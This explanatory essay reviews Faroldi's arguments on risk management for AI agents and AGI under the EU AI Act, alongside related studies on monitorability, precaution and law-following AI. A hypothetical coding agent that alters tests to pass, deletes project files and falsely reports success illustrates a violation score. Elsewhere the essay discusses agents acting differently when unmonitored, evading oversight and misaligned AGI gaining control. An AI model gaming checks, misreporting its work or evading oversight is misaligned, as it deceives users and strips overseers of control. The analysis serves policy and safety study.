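The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which don't require an intended purpose. In the talk, Faroldi objects that the documentation duties do nothing about the dangers at issue, that model evaluations rely mostly on benchmarks rather than real use around the world, and that current architectures seem difficult to prove safe. The policy brief adds an objection to the concept of systemic risk itself. Because the Act's definition refers to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects", providers still have to foresee and list harms in advance. They are unlikely to manage this for society as a whole if they can't do it for a general agent in an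 office.

In the brief, Faroldi is more favourable to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can follow to show compliance with the rules for general-purpose models. He served on a working group for it. The Code lists sources of systemic risk that fit agents well, such as the ability to plan over long periods, evade human oversight or replicate. It also lists tendencies such as "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard to legal duties). Faroldi thinks the Code identifies the problem but doesn't solve it, because its remedies are still those of product safety: filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests, and releasing access in stages. But an agent may cause harm through a long sequence of actions that each look innocent.

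Faroldi's example of manipulation is convincing, since an agent could deceive someone through a series of messages that would each pass a filter. His example of loss of control is less convincing. Faroldi says that filtering outputs cannot mitigate this risk, because the risk arises precisely when an agent gets around such controls. But a control can reduce a risk even if it is sometimes evaded, as locks do with burglary. An agent would have to get past the filter, and the attempt may be visible.

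The brief also understates what the Code requires. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, every provider of a model with systemic risk who follows the Code must assess loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Evaluations must be open-ended and must test the model within larger systems that include tools, for example as an agent pursuing a goal over time. Providers must keep monitoring after release, and must restrict deployment or refrain from it if they find the risk unacceptable. Faroldi's complaint that the burden falls on assessment before deployment is therefore only partly right. His complaint about remedies is stronger, since Gardhouse and colleagues describe agent-level safeguards as still "emerging".

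### Whether the existing rules are enough

The European Commission says the Act already covers agents. For example, the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply to them, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as carrying systemic risk. But the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and says it will consider further strategies if necessary.

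Nannini and colleagues find that the existing framework addresses the risks of agents in principle, and that what an agent does matters more than how it works. For example, an agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one with the same architecture that summarizes meeting notes only has to meet transparency duties.

Nannini and colleagues worry mainly about drift, meaning changes in an agent's behaviour after its provider has assessed it. The assessment still holds if the agent picks tools from a documented list, because the provider could have foreseen and tested this. But it may no longer describe the system if the agent finds new ways to combine its tools, extends the scope of its work or learns to get around oversight. These changes are close to what Faroldi calls new means and new intermediate goals. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody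 can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, and so cannot be placed on the EU market. They wrote this in April 2026, before the postponement, so this restriction will apply only from the new dates.

In practice, this comes close to Faroldi's conclusion about AGI, but for a different reason. Nannini and colleagues think the requirements make sense and the agent fails to meet them. They also suggest that a provider could, for example, save regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and settings, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a threshold. This offers only limited reassurance. They assign systems that change their own goals without outside control to "the domain of science fiction", so their analysis doesn't cover the most extreme clause of Faroldi's definition. They also see a deep tension between product law,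 which treats a modification as a separate event like a software update, and agents that change continuously.

Gardhouse and colleagues say the Act tacitly assumes that AI systems have clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks and clearly divided responsibilities. They argue that these assumptions become "brittle" for agents. This supports much of Faroldi's case, though "brittle" is a weaker word than "impossible".

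Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) offer a different reply in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, arguing that regulators can quantify risk under the Act even for harms to things like privacy or democracy. On their "severity-first" approach, a regulator first ranks harms by severity, without having to put a price on each, and then estimates probability only for those that are severe enough. This suits catastrophic harms, which might otherwise look minor once multiplied by a tiny probability.

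They also show that an estimate of risk depends heavily on which event's probability is measured. Suppose an agent causes a serious harm in one task out of ten million, and people give it a hundred million tasks a year. The probability of serious harm in any one task is tiny, but we should expect about ten such harms a year. A provider could exploit this by reporting whichever figure makes its agent look safer. It could even collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and warn against leaving the method to providers.

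Their proposal mostly addresses measurement, and they admit that some events are too rare or too far in the future for anyone to measure their probability. It helps less with general agents that have no specific purpose, because it weighs a system's risks against the benefits of its intended purpose, and both are hard to assess without one.

A more direct challenge comes from the research centre that Faroldi directs. In *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework*, Fina agrees that general-purpose agents break the assumptions behind Article 9, but proposes a new risk framework instead of abandoning the concept of risk. Developers rate each risk against an agent's autonomy, real-world impact, goal-directedness and generality, then add safeguards and rate it again. In Fina's example, the risk that users become emotionally attached to simulated characters falls from high to medium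 after developers add measures such as telling users that the character is a computer program. The ratings depend on judgement, and the method covers only risks that someone has thought of. Still, it identifies a particular risk of an agent with open-ended goals, something Faroldi's argument seems to rule out.

### Unknown risks and testing

Recent evidence bears on two of Faroldi's claims about Article 9, that nobody can identify the risks of AGI and that testing won't help.

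In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the documents in which twelve AI companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. One criterion was a commitment to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, for instance through open-ended attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. None of the companies made this commitment, and all twelve scored 10% or less on this criterion. Amazon, G42 and Nvidia came closest, saying that their tests might turn up new or emerging risks.

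These low scores don't show that the task is impossible, because Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, and a company may look for new risks without promising to. Some companies did better on finding risks after release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% for having a process for this, and Meta scored 75% for planning to add newly found risks to its assessments. Waiting until after release is reasonable for many harms, but not for one that would leave nobody able to respond. The scores also predate Anthropic's new policy of February 2026. They support a narrower claim, that developers had promised very little about unknown risks.

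The evidence on testing is more favourable to Faroldi. In the talk, Faroldi cited early signs that Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, changed its behaviour during tests. The example in the slides shows only that the model seemed to notice a test, not that it behaved differently as a result. But Gardhouse and colleagues point to later research indicating that agents can follow instructions when they expect monitoring and act differently when they don't, so their good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. The British government's AI Security Institute writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, so people also need to track what the agents do in use.

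Developers often use one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. This could catch the harmful sequences of innocent-looking steps that Faroldi worries about. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they expected. Testing can also be risky. Among recent cases in which agents did not behave as intended, the institute mentions an incident during its own tests.

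A provider can still run the tests that Article 9 requires, contrary to Faroldi's claim that testing is out of the question. But a good result is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a coffee machine, because an agent, unlike a coffee machine, may behave differently when it is being tested.

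## What follows for building AGI, and how Faroldi's view has changed

In a 2024 talk, Faroldi claimed that existential risks "should never be acceptable" and that the only precaution left is maximin or "an extreme precautionary principle". Together, these claims imply a ban on AGI for as long as nobody can guarantee that it is aligned.

The ban covers only deployment, so a company could still build an AGI and study it in its own data centre. But if a misaligned AGI can take control of humanity's future, it might be able to start doing so from there. To be consistent, the ban would have to restrict some development too.

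### Ruling out a risk that nobody can estimate

One can consistently hold that an existential risk is always too severe and that nobody can estimate how severe it is, because we can reject an outcome without measuring it. The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and a regulator could likewise put extinction in a forbidden category without assigning a number to its severity.

The regulator would still need a probability. If every chance above zero counts, the rule forbids almost any powerful technology, including AI models already on sale. No test can show that a chance is zero. If an agent completes a million independent test tasks without causing a particular harm, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of that harm per task is below about three in a million, provided the tests resemble real use.

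Adding safeguards doesn't bring the chance to zero either. Suppose ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of them add nothing. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compare seven real techniques in Zhang, Pengelly and colleagues' *Agentic AI*, a collection of abstracts from October 2025, and find that these plausibly share many ways of failing. For instance, very rapid progress in AI might cause all but one to fail, and that one doesn't work on current kinds of AI system.

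A regulator could instead accept chances below some threshold, which is closer to Article 9's requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable. But then someone has to estimate the probability, which Faroldi considers difficult. His rule therefore either forbids far more than AGI or depends on the kind of estimate he distrusts.

### What maximin implies

Maximin seems to avoid this problem because it ignores probabilities. Under maximin, we shouldn't build AGI if building it could lead to extinction and not building it couldn't. But humanity could also die out without AGI, for example through an engineered pandemic. The worst outcome is extinction either way, so maximin favours neither option. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 3% without AGI and 1% with it, because AGI would help us to stop pandemics. Maximin still ranks the two options equally, and it would do the same if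 the chance with AGI were 90%.

Considering outcomes worse than extinction may not break the tie, because a misaligned AGI and a totalitarian regime without AGI might both keep people alive in permanent misery.

A precautionary principle can do better if it forbids actions that might *cause* a catastrophe and does not count catastrophes that might happen anyway. It then rules out building AGI. Its defenders have to explain why deaths that AGI would cause should count for more than deaths it would prevent. Many people think killing is worse than letting die, but it is less clear that a government choosing for everyone should accept a higher overall chance of extinction to avoid being the cause.

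If a single company stops, a competitor may build a misaligned AGI instead, so the worst outcome of stopping is the same as the worst outcome of continuing. Maximin can therefore favour stopping only for someone who can stop everybody.

This makes it important who controls the technology. Faroldi ends the talk by asking whether diffused research would be better than "the oligarchy of a few companies", whether states should fund the technology and perhaps militarize it, and whether an international organization should control the hardware. He doesn't answer these questions. Controlling hardware could help enforce a ban, since training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, but spreading research among many groups would make a ban harder to enforce.

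### Should the worst outcome guide policy?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, also distrust calculations of existential risk, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers about AI escaping human control and found that such calculations were very common. They argue that the numbers make speculation look objective and turn authors into "experts". Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, infrastructure and politics. Bareis and colleagues therefore want to shift attention from the worst possible consequences of AI to how AI is embedded in society. They list questions to ask about any claim of existential risk, such as whether it treats catastrophe as calculable and whether the people making it stand to gain from the attention.

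Faroldi thus agrees with Bareis and colleagues that the probabilities are unreliable, but he infers that the worst case should determine what we do, and they infer that it shouldn't. Neither conclusion follows from unreliable probabilities alone, because knowing very little about how likely a takeover is gives us no reason to treat it as either certain or negligible.

Bareis and colleagues go further and describe these futures as "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize. Their review doesn't establish this, because it shows that many papers argue badly for the danger, which could still be real. Their literature search also dates from September 2024, so it misses most research on today's agents.

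Their advice is still useful to someone who takes the control argument seriously. Whether an AI could gain control depends partly on how people have embedded it: which systems it can reach, who can switch it off, and how much a company or government would lose by switching it off. We can study these things now without estimating the probability of extinction.

### From product safety to alignment

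Besides the ban, Faroldi's main proposal in the talk is to move "from product safety to agent alignment". A regulator would ask whether an agent's goals fit what people want, instead of listing the ways a product might hurt someone. But alignment comes in degrees, and nobody can currently prove that an agent is aligned, so the regulator would have to judge how misaligned the agent is and how much harm this is likely to do. That seems very similar to estimating a risk.

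Noriega and Casanovas, in *From the Pascal Wager to Value Engineering*, also make this connection, but as defenders of conventional risk management. They treat extinction as a "latent" risk, an enormous harm with a very small likelihood, and compare reasoning about it to Pascal's wager. In the meantime, they would manage less remote risks by familiar means such as prevention, oversight, liability and insurance. Like Faroldi, they trace the risk specific to AI to autonomy. They propose building systems whose alignment with explicit values people can measure objectively. They argue that if we can measure how well a system avoids a stated harm, we can also design systems that keep the risk of that harm within bounds.

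This works only for harms that somebody has stated. Their claim that extinction is very unlikely also lacks support. They present it as the view of the AI researcher Stuart Russell, but the testimony they quote gives no probability. Still, their link between alignment and risk is close to the one Faroldi made in 2025.

### Risk for partially aligned agents

Faroldi's contribution to *Agentic AI*, an abstract called "Risk for AI Agents", begins with the familiar complaint that agents lack a fixed purpose and do unforeseen things. Faroldi then departs from the talk by arguing that most of the interesting agents are neither perfectly aligned nor openly misaligned, and that for these agents "a quantitative notion of risk becomes tractable".

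The proposal starts with a *policy*, a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. If we can specify the policy an aligned agent would follow, even if nobody has built such an agent, then the risk of a real agent is how far we should expect it to deviate from that policy. Faroldi works this out for Markovian agents, whose next action depends only on the present situation.

He also divides the agent into an epistemic part, its beliefs about the world, and a bouletic part, its goals. He uses the beliefs as a proxy for the probability of harm, and the goals to help define the harm's severity as a deviation from the desired course of action. The proxy is questionable because an agent that wrongly believes a folder is unimportant will assign a low probability to doing harm by deleting it, but its mistake doesn't make the harm less likely. An evaluator would do better to use their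 own probabilities and treat the agent's beliefs as evidence about what it will do.

This is a change of view, since the talk rejected risk management for all agential systems. However, Faroldi can still maintain that nobody can isolate the *particular* risks a real agent poses, because the new measure compares the agent's behaviour as a whole with a standard.

### Two measures for bounded agents

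In the 2026 policy brief, Faroldi separates bounded agents from general ones. A bounded agent works in a constrained environment. His examples are a coding agent confined to a sandbox, which is an isolated environment for developing software, and a medical assistant that sorts patients according to a fixed protocol. He proposes two ways to measure the risk of such agents:

- *The performance gap* is the difference between how well an ideally aligned agent would do and how well the actual agent does, on average.
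- *The violation score* adds up the probabilities that the agent will break each of a set of rules. The rules may forbid certain states or actions, or forbid deception.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes a test fail. The agent works in a sandbox, and an evaluator has run it on the task many times and scored the results:

| What the agent does | Score | Ideal agent | Actual agent |
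|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 100 | 100% | 90% |
| Changes the test so that it passes | 0 | 0% | 8% |
| Deletes the project's files | −500 | 0% | 2% |

The ideal agent scores 100. The actual agent scores 0.90 × 100 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × (−500) = 80 on average, so the performance gap is 20. The rare deletions account for 12 of those points and the altered tests for 8.

Suppose the rules forbid changing tests, deleting the project and deceiving the user. Suppose also that the agent falsely reports that it has fixed the bug in half of the cases where it changes the test. The violation score is then 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.14, or about 14 broken rules per hundred tasks. An evaluator who thinks deletion is ten times as bad as the other violations can multiply the probability of deletion by ten, which raises the score to 0.32.

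Both numbers depend on the agent's environment as well as the agent. If the agent can't delete files in the sandbox, and fixes the bug in those cases instead, the gap falls to 8 and the unweighted violation score to 0.12. If the agent works on a company's only copy of its customer records, and deletion therefore scores −50,000, the gap rises to 1,010. A result from one environment doesn't carry over to another, so providers would have to measure again whenever they gave an agent new access. Fina's framework for agents has a "Revision" phase for this reason, in which developers update their assessment when an agent's capabilities or conditions of use change.

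An agent that does nothing scores 0, so its performance gap is 100, five times that of an agent that deletes the whole project in one case out of fifty. Yet the agent that does nothing has a violation score of zero. Because the performance gap counts uselessness as a kind of risk, the violation score is the better measure for safety regulation.

Faroldi's definition also doesn't give us enough to measure the gap. He defines it using a preference relation over trajectories, the whole sequences of actions and results that an agent might produce. A preference relation only ranks trajectories, and we can't subtract one rank from another. We need to know *how much* worse it is to delete a project than to alter a test. An evaluator can manage this in a sandbox. If human extinction were a possible result, the evaluator would again face the problem of putting extinction on the same scale as other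 harms.

### Why the measures fail for general agents

To measure the performance gap, an evaluator has to know what an ideally aligned agent would do. This is fairly easy when the task is to fix one bug. For an agent that helps people with whatever they need, the evaluator would have to know the best response to almost any situation in human life. Anyone who could specify those responses would already have solved most of the alignment problem.

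The evaluator can compute the violation score without an ideal agent, but needs the probability of each violation across everything the agent might do. A thousand runs in a sandbox can provide these probabilities if the agent will be used in the same sandbox. Those runs are little help in estimating them for an agent that may next week be negotiating a lease or running an advertising campaign with tools that didn't exist when it was tested.

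Faroldi says in the brief that these estimates are "precisely what cannot be done" for truly general agents. That is too strong for the violation score, because records of real use could supply the probabilities of ordinary violations, as accident records do for drivers. They could not supply the probability of a catastrophe that nobody would survive to record. The measure therefore works for frequent and moderate harms, even in general agents, but not for the existential harms that the 2024 paper was about.

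It is also unclear when an agent stops being bounded. Many users will give a coding agent internet access, then an email account, then a credit card. Faroldi requires only that the setting be "sufficiently closed", but a regulator would need a more precise criterion.

### Governing general agents by norms

For general agents, Faroldi proposes that we look at how we deal with one another. The law doesn't assign human beings an intended purpose and list their foreseeable misuses. It imposes duties and prohibitions on them, on the assumption that they can understand these, treat them as reasons and answer for violations. According to the brief, this is possible because human agents meet three conditions:

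1. They are *reason-responsive*: they can change their behaviour because a norm gives them a reason to, and not only because of rewards and penalties.
2. They are so unpredictable that no finite set of physical constraints could govern everything they might do.
3. They are so opaque that an observer can't reliably tell whether they accept a norm or merely comply with it.

Faroldi thinks sufficiently general AI agents meet all three conditions. But he says they are reason-responsive "by construction if properly designed", which assumes that developers know how to design them properly. The other two conditions, unpredictability and opacity, don't help make governance by norms possible. Physical constraints aren't enough because the agents are unpredictable, and their opacity is a reason to worry that norms won't be enough either.

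The brief draws on *law-following AI*, a 2025 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to design agents that obey human laws. Faroldi wants such agents to treat the law as a reason for action and not as one cost among others. Suppose an agent could earn its user €1,000 by breaking a data protection rule, with a 1% chance of a €10,000 fine. The expected fine is only €100, so an agent that weighs costs against gains will break the rule. A law-following agent would not consider the option. Faroldi says that to build one, developers would have to separate evaluative from technical information in the reward function, which scores an agent's behaviour during training, and use architectures that support accepting norms.

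One objection is that an agent may comply with a norm without accepting it, and human law mostly tolerates this. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only for fear of a fine is still obeying the law. This works because the police catch enough offenders and no driver is powerful enough to ignore them. An agent that merely complies becomes dangerous when it can act unobserved or is too powerful for anyone to punish, and both would be true of an AGI that could take control. Acceptance therefore matters most for the systems that worry Faroldi most, and under the third condition we can't check for it by watching what they do. Developers would need other evidence, perhaps from studying a system's internal workings.

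Liu Ziyang suggests a way round this in *Agentic AI*. On this account, we can hold a system to norms if it revises its conduct when someone points out a violation, keeps track of its commitments, and retracts or repairs what it has done wrong. The system doesn't have to *really* accept the norms, because a good enough simulation of giving and responding to reasons is sufficient. This may settle when it makes sense to blame a machine, but it doesn't make the machine safe, since an agent could do all of this while people are watching and something else when they are not.

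Legal norms also do not prevent some dangers. The misaligned AGIs in the control argument might gain much of their influence lawfully, by buying companies, winning contracts and giving advice that people choose to follow.

According to the brief, this second path determines which agents people may deploy at all, but the brief gives no test for deciding. A regulator would have to ask how confident we must be that a general agent accepts its norms before we release it, which is again a question about what probability of a very bad outcome is acceptable. In 2024 Faroldi's answer to that question was "never". Neither "existential risk" nor "maximin" appears in the brief.

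### The recommendations

Faroldi makes four recommendations to the EU:

1. The AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing AI, should commission an independent study of whether providers can meaningfully apply Article 9 to agents now on the market.
2. Legislators and standards bodies should create a separate way of assessing agents, based on the probability that they will break defined rules. It could supplement or replace assessment by intended purpose.
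3. The next Code of Practice should set different safeguards for tool-like systems and for agents. For agents, these would include an ability to recognize and act on norms, checks that their goals don't drift, and tests that look for harmful sequences of actions as well as harmful outputs.
4. The Commission should study what laws and institutions general agents would require. The study would cover when the law could impose duties on an AI, and who pays for the harm it does, for instance through mandatory insurance or liability for developers.

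These proposals are much more moderate than a ban. The study of Article 9 even treats as open a question that Faroldi had considered settled in the talk. The violation score is the most practical, because standards bodies could start work on it with today's agents. Insurance and liability are sensible for ordinary damage, but they can't compensate anyone for extinction, and a developer who doesn't expect to survive to pay has little reason to fear them.

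### Reception

The scholarly catalogue OpenAlex counted 11 citations of the 2024 paper by May 2026. One is from a 2026 review, *AI Risk: Structuring the Debate*. Its *Supplementary Materials (AI Risk)* list Faroldi's paper among 81 studies that contain at least a minimal discussion of what "risk" means in relation to AI, but don't comment on his argument. Neither Bareis and colleagues nor Noriega and Casanovas cite the paper, although they deal with the same problem. No sustained reply seems to have appeared, so the most substantial changes to the argument so far are Faroldi's own.
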